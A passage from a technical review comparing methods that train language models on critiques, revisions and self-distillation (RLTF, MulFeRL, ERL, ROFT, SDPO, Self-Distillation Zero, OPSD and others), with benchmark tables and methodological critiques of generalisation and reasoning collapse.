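LitBench: (8.80 − 6.83) / (9.20 − 6.83) = 1.97/2.37 = 83%

The same arithmetic for both methods gives the following table.

| | RLTF-SD: R | Share | Remaining gain | RLTF-FM: R | Share | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 89.6 | 82% | 9.4 | 91.0 | 94% | 3.0 |
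| Binary Matrix | 98.9 | 98% | 1.3 | 99.3 | 98% | 1.5 |
| Shortest Path | 89.2 | 88% | 6.2 | 97.6 | 88% | 7.1 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 72.5 | 11% | 17.7 | 77.1 | 17% | 20.4 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 76.5 | 19% | 16.7 | 79.3 | 33% | 15.7 |
| LitBench | 9.20 | 83% | 0.40 | 8.60 | 89% | 0.20 |

Most of the benefit of a critique appears in the first attempt on the puzzles and the stories, but less than half does on maths. On LitBench, RLTF-FM keeps a larger share of that benefit, but RLTF-SD's first stories score higher, at 8.80 against 8.40.

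Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training tasks resemble the test. The same program generated the training and test puzzles, and both sets of stories came from LitBench, whereas the maths problems came from different collections. This probably explains part of the difference, since the story-trained RLTF-SD model beat GRPO by 1.97 points on LitBench but by only 0.79 on WritingBench, a broader writing test with a different judge.

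The content of the critiques probably matters too. A critique of one Shortest Path puzzle can teach a habit that works on every grid, such as checking all four directions from each cell, but a critique of a maths problem may help only with that problem. In one printed example, the model has to maximise a sum of cubes and gets the last addition wrong. The critique gives the correct total, 56,841, and the second attempt reaches it. Training on that answer is unlikely to help with the next problem, except perhaps by encouraging more careful addition.

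The untrained model's scores fit this explanation. Before training, a critique raised Llama's MATH500 score from 37.6% to 58.3% but left its Shortest Path score at 3.4%. On maths, the model could use the critiques immediately, and they still added 17.7 points after RLTF-SD training on DAPO, compared with 20.7 before. On the puzzles, the model first had to learn a method, after which it needed the critic much less.

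A weak control inflates some of the puzzle shares. Song and colleagues found that single-turn GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" to every Shortest Path grid. If about 38% of the test grids have no route, this would explain why both GRPO runs scored almost exactly the same. A GRPO run that stopped giving the same answer every time would have a higher C, so less of the gain would count as carried over. The critiques clearly helped the model stop, but other ways of encouraging exploration might have worked too.

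The maths shares may err in the other direction and be too low, because R comes from an unusually good loop. A much larger critic's knowledge accounts for part of its score. During training, the loop also stopped as soon as a first attempt was right, which requires knowing the right answer. If the team scored second turns in the same way, revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. A deployed loop would have neither advantage. If it reached only 60% on MATH500, the share for the DAPO run would be 2.2/7.4, or 30%, and the remaining gain would be 5.2 points instead of 17.7.

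Two-turn training also produces up to twice as many responses per question, and the comparison doesn't include a single-turn run with the extra samples. Another experiment by Song and colleagues partly makes up for this. When they replaced the critiques with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, RLTF-SD did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gains.

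### Tests by other teams

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RLTF-FM with GRPO on two other models, using GPT-4o as the critic and 4,000 maths problems for training. Average single-pass accuracy over eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge was 39.1% with RLTF-FM and 39.6% with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-4B, it was 62.8% with RLTF-FM and 61.2% with GRPO. These differences are much smaller than the ones Song and colleagues found on the puzzles, and they agree better with the low shares for maths.

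The choice of critic mattered. When a frozen copy of the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the critiques, RLTF-FM scored 59.7%, below GRPO. A developer without a stronger model might therefore gain nothing from this method.

MulFeRL gives feedback only on questions where all eight attempts fail. The model then makes eight new attempts with the feedback, for up to two rounds. If only some succeed, GRPO trains on that group. If all succeed, a separate loss makes the new successes more probable and the old failures less probable. MulFeRL averaged 46.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 68.4% on Qwen3-4B, about seven points above GRPO on each. With the untrained model as critic, MulFeRL still reached 65.6% on Qwen3-4B.

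MulFeRL improves the single pass even though it leaves the feedback in the prompt during the update, which weakens the argument that the feedback has to be removed. One possible reason is that MulFeRL gives feedback only on the hardest questions and trains on the rest without it, so most updates still apply to first attempts. But MulFeRL also uses more compute than GRPO, and Li and colleagues don't compare it with a GRPO run that uses the same amount of compute by making extra attempts at hard questions.

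ERL did less well when another team tested it. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix problems in real software projects. They compared several kinds of training text and tested each model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task and no reflection.

| What the model learned from | Tasks solved (%) |
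|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 44.2 |
| Successful retries and the reflections that led to them (adapted from ERL) | 45.6 |
| A stronger model's critiques | 46.0 |
| Its own successful revisions, with the first attempt in the prompt | 46.8 |
| Its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
| Rewards for its attempts (GRPO) | 48.0 |
| Its own explanations of its attempts (ROFT) | 49.2 |

ERL gained 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Training the model to imitate its own attempts, without checking whether they worked, did slightly better, so the corrections showed no added benefit in this test. The test wasn't quite fair to ERL, because this version learned only from successful retries and the reflections that led to them, while the original also applies GRPO to the first attempts. The differences are also small, and a single run over 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order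 of the methods could easily change.

The method at the bottom of the table, ROFT (retrospection-only fine-tuning), has no second attempt. After each task, the model writes four short explanations of a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. Training makes the model more likely to produce these explanations but never targets its actions directly. ROFT resembles RLTF-FM without the rewards or the larger critic.

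ROFT solved only six more tasks than GRPO, but it learned faster. It solved 49.0% after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. ROFT scored the same 49.2% when the model wrote its explanations without seeing the final test result. With a 9-billion-parameter model, ROFT solved 58.8% and GRPO 55.8%. ROFT also made a little progress on two tasks that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. After training on each task alone, it reached solve rates of 1.8% and 3.3%.

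Light and colleagues suspect that ERL's transfer step limited its performance. The model writes the retry with a reflection in the prompt, then is trained to produce that retry without the reflection. In one of their examples, the model renamed a clashing parameter in one function but left the same clash in a second function, and the tests failed. If a reflection named the second function, the model would go straight to it on the retry. Training on that retry without the reflection would teach the model to edit the second function for no visible reason.

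The same mismatch affects RLTF-SD and plain fine-tuning on revised answers, and the factor of more than 10⁶¹ that Song and colleagues measured on AIME problems is a sign of it. SDPO, another 2026 method, avoids part of the mismatch by training on the model's own first attempt and using the feedback only to score the tokens.

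## Token-by-token training from a copy of the model that has seen the error

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which needs no second attempt, unlike ERL and RLTF-SD. The model answers the question, and a copy of the model with the feedback in its prompt then computes its own probability for each token of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. This is on-policy self-distillation, with the model as the student and the copy as the teacher.

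### The loss and a token it marks down

For a question x, feedback f and an answer y written by the student, the loss is

L(θ) = average of Σₜ KL( p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and the dot stands for every possible next token. The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. Training holds the teacher's distribution fixed, because otherwise the loss could fall simply because the teacher became more like the student and stopped using the feedback.

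In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B is prompted to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model ends its range at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the teacher scores the same function with this feedback in its context, most tokens keep roughly the same probability, but the "+ 1" becomes much less likely.

As an invented example, suppose that after "range(1, n" the student gives the plus sign a probability of 90% and the closing bracket 10%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The update weights each candidate by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The plus sign gets log(0.05/0.90) = −2.9 and the bracket gets log(0.95/0.10) = +2.3. Where the two models agree, the weight is log 1 = 0. GRPO would give every token of a failed function the same negative weight, including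 the correct ones. On the dachshund problem, SDPO would give a negative weight to the token that ends the program while the answer is still in minutes.

For code, the feedback consists of error messages or failed tests, plus a correct program if another attempt at the same question succeeded. On tasks without such messages, the teacher is given only the successful attempt. The teacher adds little computation because it calculates probabilities for an existing answer instead of generating a new one. Accuracy depended on how fast the teacher changed. The best accuracy was 36.1% when the teacher's weights followed the student's at every step, 48.8% when the teacher was frozen at the start, and about 50% when it changed slowly.

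The student's targets still depend on feedback that the student won't have at inference. If the teacher's prompt contains the answer 17, the teacher will give "17" a high probability even where the working has not established it, and the student learns to guess. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this privileged information leakage.

### SDPO on code, science and tool use

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful second attempts, which is similar to training on revised answers, reached 42.7%.

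Before training, the teacher solved 42.5% of the problems when it wrote its own answers with the feedback in view. The trained student therefore did better in a single pass than the old model did with feedback. GRPO came within about a point of the old model with feedback, so most of that improvement didn't require feedback. The teacher's accuracy also rose during training, so the 42.5% is not R, the trained model's score with refinement.

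The researchers held back test questions for science and tool use. The science questions are multiple choice, and in the tool-use tasks the model must make the right call to a piece of software, given its description. The table gives the best accuracy reached within five hours of training.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: untrained | GRPO | SDPO | Olmo-3-7B: untrained | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
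| Chemistry | 41.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 | 22.8 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 37.7 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 30.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 16.2 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials | 58.9 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 57.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Hübotter and colleagues report overall averages of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Nearly all of that lead comes from the two chemistry results, without which SDPO's average is only about 0.4 points higher. In biology, SDPO scores lower than GRPO with both models.

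SDPO's answers were also more than three times shorter on average, and eleven times shorter for Olmo in chemistry. On a question about how a molecule divides between water and an oily solvent, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and the remark "Wait I'm going in circles", and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. But its printed reasoning notes that the molecule has both water-loving and water-repelling parts, says such values typically fall between 2 and 3, and picks the option in that range. This is an informed guess rather than a calculation, which may be enough on a multiple-choice test.

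The benefit depended on the model's ability to use feedback. With Qwen3, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, but with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

### Code problems outside the training set

The LiveCodeBench result has a serious weakness because the researchers trained and tested on the same 131 problems. They held back half of each problem's software tests, but a program that passes one half will usually pass the other. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead split the problems into two equal groups, trained on one and tested on the other. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

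| Change (points) | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its training problems by 18.4 points, even when measured with hidden software tests. SDPO led GRPO on these problems after 80 steps, the length of the original comparison, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160. The SDPO models also wrote fewer different solutions to each training problem, as one would expect if they were memorising programs.

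A developer who wants better single-pass answers to new questions therefore can't rely on the 48.8%. The split leaves only about 65 problems for training, and SDPO might have generalised better from a larger set. But the gains from GRPO training on the same 65 problems did transfer to new ones to some extent.

Memorising does no harm when the only goal is to solve the current question. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on one hard problem at a time, updating the model's weights after each failed attempt instead of adding the attempt and its feedback to a conversation. The starting model solved these problems less than 3% of the time, even with 64 tries. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as a refinement conversation to reach the same chance of success. Here training does replace refinement, but it happens at inference and has to start again for the next question.

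### Self-Distillation Zero

SDPO's teacher is often given a correct solution, but the teacher in *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is given only the student's attempt and whether it was right. Most models can't make much use of that information alone, so the method first trains the model to revise and then uses the trained model as the teacher.

In the first phase, the model answers 10,000 questions once each. For a wrong answer, the prompt continues with a sentence telling the model that the response is incorrect and that it will start over. For a right answer, the sentence announces a rephrasing. The model writes three revisions of each answer, and He and colleagues keep 6,000 examples in which the revision is right. They fine-tune the model on these with two losses:

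L = L_revision + L_generation

L_revision = −average of log p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁, c)

L_generation = −average of log p_θ(y₁, c, y₂ | x)

y₁ is the first answer, c is the linking sentence and y₂ is the revision. The first loss trains the model to revise an answer it has been given. The second trains it to write the whole sequence from the question alone, including the faulty draft and the restart. After this phase, a single response often contains a refinement loop, so the model runs once but writes far more.

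The second phase is meant to train the student to answer correctly without first making an error and correcting it. The student answers each of 9,000 new questions once. The frozen reviser acts as the teacher. Its prompt includes the student's answer and whether that answer was correct, and it calculates a probability for every token of the same answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using a loss with the same form as SDPO's. When the answer is wrong, most of the difference between student and teacher falls on a small share of the tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher gives a lower probability to a false argument from symmetry and a higher probability to the start of a solution with coordinates.

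The table gives averages over six maths tests and two code tests. He and colleagues trained the models on maths and on code separately.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning on its own right answers | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| After revision training (phase 1) | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| After distillation (phase 2) | 60.3 | 51.5 |

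The control, fine-tuning on the model's own right answers, accounts for 4.5 points of Qwen's 10.5-point gain, which leaves 6.0 for the revisions and the distillation. All the methods generated roughly the same number of tokens during training. GRPO saw each question only once, so it might have improved with longer training, but doubling its attempts per question raised its maths average only from 51.7% to 52.3%, compared with 57.3% for Self-Distillation Zero.

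Self-Distillation Zero's results did not depend on testing it on problems it had trained on, unlike SDPO's results on code. It led on all the tests from other sources, though GRPO did better on held-out questions from the maths collection used for training, at 62.9% against 60.4%.

Its ablations are consistent with the earlier evidence that learning to revise does little for the first answer. Qwen averaged 52.2% when trained with L_revision alone, below the fine-tuning control, and 56.4% with L_generation alone. Skipping the first phase and distilling from the untrained model gave 51.4%. So the draft and its correction helped most when the model learned to write both in one response.

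He and colleagues then let the Qwen models revise their answers to 2024 AIME problems, telling each model whether its first answer was right.

| Qwen3-4B, 2024 AIME | Tokens in first answer | First answer (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,708 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| GRPO | 4,432 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| After phase 1 | 8,458 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| After phase 2 | 3,518 | 68.3 | 73.6 |

Distillation more than halved the length of the first answer and made it slightly more accurate. The answer is only about 5% shorter than the untrained model's, though, so the method mostly removes the extra text that its own first phase added. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me start over", which became common in the first phase, also became rarer. He and colleagues take this to mean that the model has internalised its revisions. In their example, the untrained model makes a false claim, the phase-1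 model makes a mistake and backtracks, and the final model avoids the mistake from the start.

A revision added 1.1 points before training and 5.3 points after both phases, so training made a refinement loop more useful rather than redundant. A deployed loop would probably gain less than 5.3 points, because no one could tell the model whether its first answer was right. After training, the first answer scored 68.3% and the revised answer 73.6%, compared with 65.2% for the GRPO control. The first answer therefore achieved 3.1 of the revised answer's 8.4-point gain over GRPO, or 37%. The main results give GRPO a lower score of 62.5% on this test, which would raise that share to 52%.

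The newly trained model is better at revising, so it can serve as the next teacher. On the maths questions, scores levelled off after about 400 steps of the second phase. Replacing the old teacher with the newly trained model added at least three more points.

### How a fuller hint changes the reasoning

Both methods shortened answers, which their papers reported as a benefit. But Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found cases where answers became both shorter and worse. They argue that a model with a solution in its prompt has little to be unsure about, and that training passes its confident style to a student that isn't shown the solution.

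They first looked at how different hints change the model's writing, without any training. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers. They chose 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong and counted ten words that often mark doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

| Hint in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
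| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The more information the hint contained, the shorter and more confident the model's answer was. Words of doubt also became rarer relative to length, from about 14 per thousand tokens without a hint to about 5 with the full solution. In the second row, a bare solution more than doubled accuracy but left most of the doubt in place, so a hint can be useful without changing the style of reasoning much.

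Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses each. The model had written one set without hints, at about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other while shown full solutions, at about 2,000 tokens per response.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
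| Trained on responses without hints | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Trained on responses with solutions in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on the second set did severe damage even though every answer in it was right. This is evidence against simple fine-tuning on revised answers, at least when the revision came from a prompt that gave away the solution. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing doubt, because the harmful responses were also a sixth as long and left out calculations and checks along with words like "wait".

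SDPO had a similar effect on maths. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 14,000 problems, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and by about 15% on AMC 2023, both maths competitions. GRPO raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0%, and the model trained with it used somewhat more words of doubt. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced SDPO's drops in accuracy but did not eliminate them.

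To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause of the damage, they went back to GRPO and penalised the ten words directly. At each of those words, they replaced the response's usual weight A by

A′ = min(A, −0.5)

so that training made those words less probable even in correct responses. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, as with SDPO, but the drop was smaller. They suggest that this is because people and models can express doubt in many other ways, which the penalty doesn't touch.

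This is better evidence than the fine-tuning test, because the training data and the rest of the method stayed the same. Penalising any ten common words might still hurt, since the penalty also works against correct responses. A run with equally frequent neutral words would help separate the two explanations. Words such as "wait" are only signs of reflection, and removing them may matter less than removing the rechecking that often follows.

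Other results support the pattern for models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports losses of 0.8 to 6.4 points for all five such models tested. It also reports results from a two-phase procedure like Self-Distillation Zero. Revision training helped both an ordinary model and a reasoning model, but the distillation phase then helped the ordinary one and hurt the reasoning one. In their main experiments, He and colleagues had used only models with short answers. They also tried a related method on Qwen3-4B, whose written reasoning can be switched on or off, and tested every version with reasoning on. Training with reasoning on lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 73.5% to 63.7%, while training with it off left the score almost unchanged at 73.3%.

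### Why chemistry gained and maths lost

SDPO made answers shorter in both subjects, so the loss of doubt alone can't explain the opposite results. Kim and colleagues attribute them to how varied the questions were. The 2,400 chemistry questions are of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and a random tenth of them formed the test. A model can learn a short routine for each type and use it on the test. The maths problems were far more varied, and the test problems came from different competitions than the training problems, so the model more often meets a problem it has no routine for and has to try an approach, notice that it fails and try another.

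They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 of the maths problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, shortening the answers further began to lower its training score relative to GRPO's. On separate competition problems, however, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest questions, and it stayed below the starting model even after training on the full collection.

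Adhinarta and colleagues found the same thing in chemistry. They trained Qwen3-8B on only the chemistry questions and tested it on all five subjects.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | GRPO on chemistry | SDPO on chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 68.9 | 77.7 |
| Biology | 30.5 | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| Materials | 59.0 | 62.3 | 36.0 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 60.3 | 46.6 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 59.1 | 30.6 |

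SDPO produced the best chemistry model, but that model lost an average of 16.6 points on the other subjects. The tool-use score varied widely between runs, but the losses in materials and physics were consistent. Training with SDPO on any of the other sciences also lowered accuracy elsewhere, while training with GRPO did not. The contrast between chemistry and maths therefore arises partly because the researchers tested the kinds of question the model had practised in chemistry, but new kinds in maths.

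Hübotter and colleagues found little such harm when they tested their code-trained model on general knowledge, writing and following instructions. Its average score fell from 43.5% to 42.4%, a slightly smaller drop than with GRPO. SDPO's short answers could suit a developer with a narrow, stable task, such as filling in calls to one company's software. Using it for a general assistant would be much riskier.

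### Whether the hint matters at all

Kim and colleagues assume that the hint's content causes the training's effects, good or bad. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this for OPSD, a method whose teacher sees a reference solution from the dataset. In the original version of OPSD, the teacher also has written reasoning switched on while the student has it off, so the two differ in more than the hint. Adhinarta and colleagues changed the teacher's reasoning mode and the solution independently to separate their effects. The scores are averages over three maths competitions for Qwen3-8B, tested with reasoning off. The model scored 19.3% before training.

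| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's reasoning on (%) | Teacher's reasoning off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

Providing the right solution worked no better than providing a solution to a different problem, and providing none worked best. The 13.8-point gain came from the reasoning mode, but without these controls it could easily have been attributed to the solution. The trained students often wrote long reasoning even with the mode switched off, and some printed the marker that closes a reasoning block when none was open.

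*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar control on three sizes of Qwen3, this time testing with reasoning on. Accuracy averaged 56.2% when the teacher had the full solution and 55.4% when it had none, against 53.5% before training. When student and teacher both reasoned and differed only in that the teacher had the solution, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

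These results apply to OPSD more than to SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone in the teacher's prompt, 42.6% with one of the model's own correct programs alone, and 48.3% with both, so the prompt's content clearly mattered. But these scores are on problems the model had practised, where a hint can help it memorise a particular program.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update to Qwen3-8B's weights with the direction that would most improve the model's reward on unseen code problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's updates hardly varied between runs, so averaging over more data would not have removed the error. With the two other models, SDPO's similarity was slightly positive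 but lower than GRPO's.

### Limiting the teacher's influence

Most proposed remedies keep the teacher but follow it less closely where the hint seems to drive its predictions. DemoPSD mixes the two distributions at every token:

target ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − α) × (student's probability)^α

The target moves towards the student as α rises. The method sets α to zero where student and teacher agree and raises it as they diverge, up to 0.15. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90% and the student gives it 10%. Even at the maximum α, the target for that token is about 82%, so the correction is mild. Small corrections can still add up because the student trains on thousands of tokens.

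Li, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the four sciences. Average accuracy was 65.1% with DemoPSD, 63.4% with SDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. The gap between DemoPSD and SDPO was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions outside the training data, where DemoPSD scored 54.4% and SDPO 46.5%.

The first result is less secure than the second. The researchers tuned the sensitivity of α separately for each science, and in biology the 2.4-point lead over SDPO disappeared at another setting. On GPQA, SDPO started at about the same level as DemoPSD but got worse during training. In chemistry it fell from a peak of 40.5% to 28.6%, while DemoPSD finished at 41.8%, so stopping SDPO early would have closed most of that gap. The GPQA comparison also leaves out GRPO, which had held up better than SDPO on unfamiliar questions in other experiments. DemoPSD has not been tested on competition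 maths, which is harder.

Two other remedies do target maths. *Purified OPSD* (2026) adds a second teacher that sees the reference solution but not the question, so its predictions show what comes from the solution alone. The method removes that part from the main teacher's signal and adds the remainder to the starting model's probabilities. It beat both the starting model and ordinary self-distillation on four models that reason at length, and preserved their reflective behaviour. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the damage mainly to points where the student spreads its probability over several continuations and the teacher pushes it away from words that express doubt. Mixing in the frozen starting model's predictions at those points raised average maths accuracy by up to 4.1 points over ordinary self-distillation. This is a weaker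 result than beating the starting model, because ordinary self-distillation often makes a reasoning model worse.

Li, Xue and colleagues found that selecting tokens by their loss or by the student's uncertainty did not help consistently across models, which is a reason for caution about methods that pick out particular tokens. Training on only the beginning of each response was safer, but it produced small gains at best, and only for some models. In the two models they trained for up to 300 steps, accuracy generally declined as training continued.

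Another approach keeps GRPO's rewards and adds the teacher's signal. In RLSD, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less probable, and the teacher sets only the size of the change. Another method applies GRPO to correct responses and self-distillation to failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tried a simpler mixture for SDPO, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's signal. It did much better than plain SDPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, which was poor at using feedback, but slightly worse with the 8-billion-parameter model. They compared the two on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixture would also protect accuracy on new problems.

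## Revision inside one long response

The first phase of Self-Distillation Zero trained a model to write a wrong answer, reject it and start again in one response. Reasoning models, which write at length before giving a final answer, do this routinely. On the dachshund problem, such a model might work out 1,200, notice that the question asks for hours, divide by 60 and check the result before showing the user 20. The developer makes one call and needs no feedback prompt or stopping rule.

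The model still has to write the revisions. In the earlier token example, one round of refinement took three calls, which together read 1,100 tokens and wrote 800. A single response containing the same text reads the 100-token question once but still writes 800 tokens, so it only partly replaces the loop. To write fewer tokens, the model would need a first answer good enough that it could skip the revisions.

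### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the later text adds. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five maths benchmarks and collected 3,427 responses from each. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line in each response that stated a possible final answer. It only had to recognise the quantity that the question asked for, not solve the problem. Human raters checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted about 94%.

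Kang and colleagues count everything after the first marked answer as reflection. They compared each marked answer with the one before it, and over 90% of the time the model was confirming what it already had, right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The token counts in their appendix give a slightly lower range, 15% to 41%.)

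The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because models repeat their answers. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per response on MATH-500. If the second statement corrects the first and five more repeat the correction, that counts as one correction and five confirmations, even though the error was fixed. And when the first answer is right, the model should confirm it. A fairer measure is the number of first-answer errors corrected by the end of the response, minus any new errors, as a share of all first-answer errors. The last column below gives this measure for Qwen3-8B.

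| Qwen3-8B | First answer (%) | Final answer (%) | Tokens after first answer | Errors removed, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 26% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 23% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 34% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 31% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 48% | 67% |

Reflection removed two-thirds of the errors on MATH-500, where there were few to begin with. Some of that reduction may be a marking artefact. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly marked an intermediate result as the first answer, a response that was right all along would be counted as a correction, and this matters most on a test with so few real errors. The largest gain for any model was 8.6 points, by Magistral-Small on Olympiad Bench.

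The definition also leaves out any revision before the first answer. If a model corrects an arithmetic slip halfway through its first solution, it is still counted as right on the first try. A reasoning model's "first answer" may therefore already include some of the revision that a refinement loop would do, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model would do without any rechecking.

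### Training on longer reflections

Kang and colleagues tested whether reflection can safely be deleted from training examples, given that it changes so few answers. They used correct responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six versions of the data by cutting the responses after the first stated answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each response then finished it from the cut. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the version with six answers per response covered 3,405 questions, while the version with one answer covered 6,754.

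They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version. With the Qwen3-8B responses, training on six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better reflection for 0.3. With the DeepSeek-R1 responses, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers.

A model writes from left to right, so nothing after the first answer can affect it. A developer could therefore cut the response off there and keep the 3.75-point gain. The training data contained extra checking, and the benefit appeared in an answer the model gave before any such checking. This result agrees with the damage Kim and colleagues found when training removed doubt from a model's reasoning. If the response isn't cut off, though, the trained models cost more to run, because they wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection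 per response.

The experiment doesn't show why the first answers improved. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer reflections show the model several ways to solve the same problem. If so, training on several separate solutions to each question, without reflection, might work just as well.

It also doesn't show that corrections help, since most of the added text would have confirmed an answer that was already right. Kang and colleagues tested corrections directly in a second experiment. For about 6,000 problems, they had two Qwen3-8B responses, one that corrected a wrong answer along the way and one in which every stated answer was right. They varied how many of the training examples contained a correction. The table shows final accuracy and the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one.

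| Examples with a correction | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama, wrong to right (%) | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen, wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.6 | 5.3 | 44.1 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 5.0 | 44.4 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 27.3 | 5.8 | 43.1 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 26.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 | 4.6 |
| None | 26.9 | 5.0 | 44.1 | 4.1 |

The bottom row is an unusually good control because it uses the same problems and the same source of responses, but no corrections. Training only on examples with corrections lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for Llama and didn't change it for Qwen. It also didn't make the models better at correcting themselves.

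This is strong evidence against fine-tuning a model to imitate another model's corrections. It is weaker evidence against methods such as PAG and CIPO, which train a model to correct its own mistakes. The SCoRe paper had already found that training on a fixed set of old mistakes transfers poorly to new ones, and here the mistakes weren't the trained model's own.

Reinforcement learning also seems to help mainly by making the first answer more accurate. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

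### Stopping early

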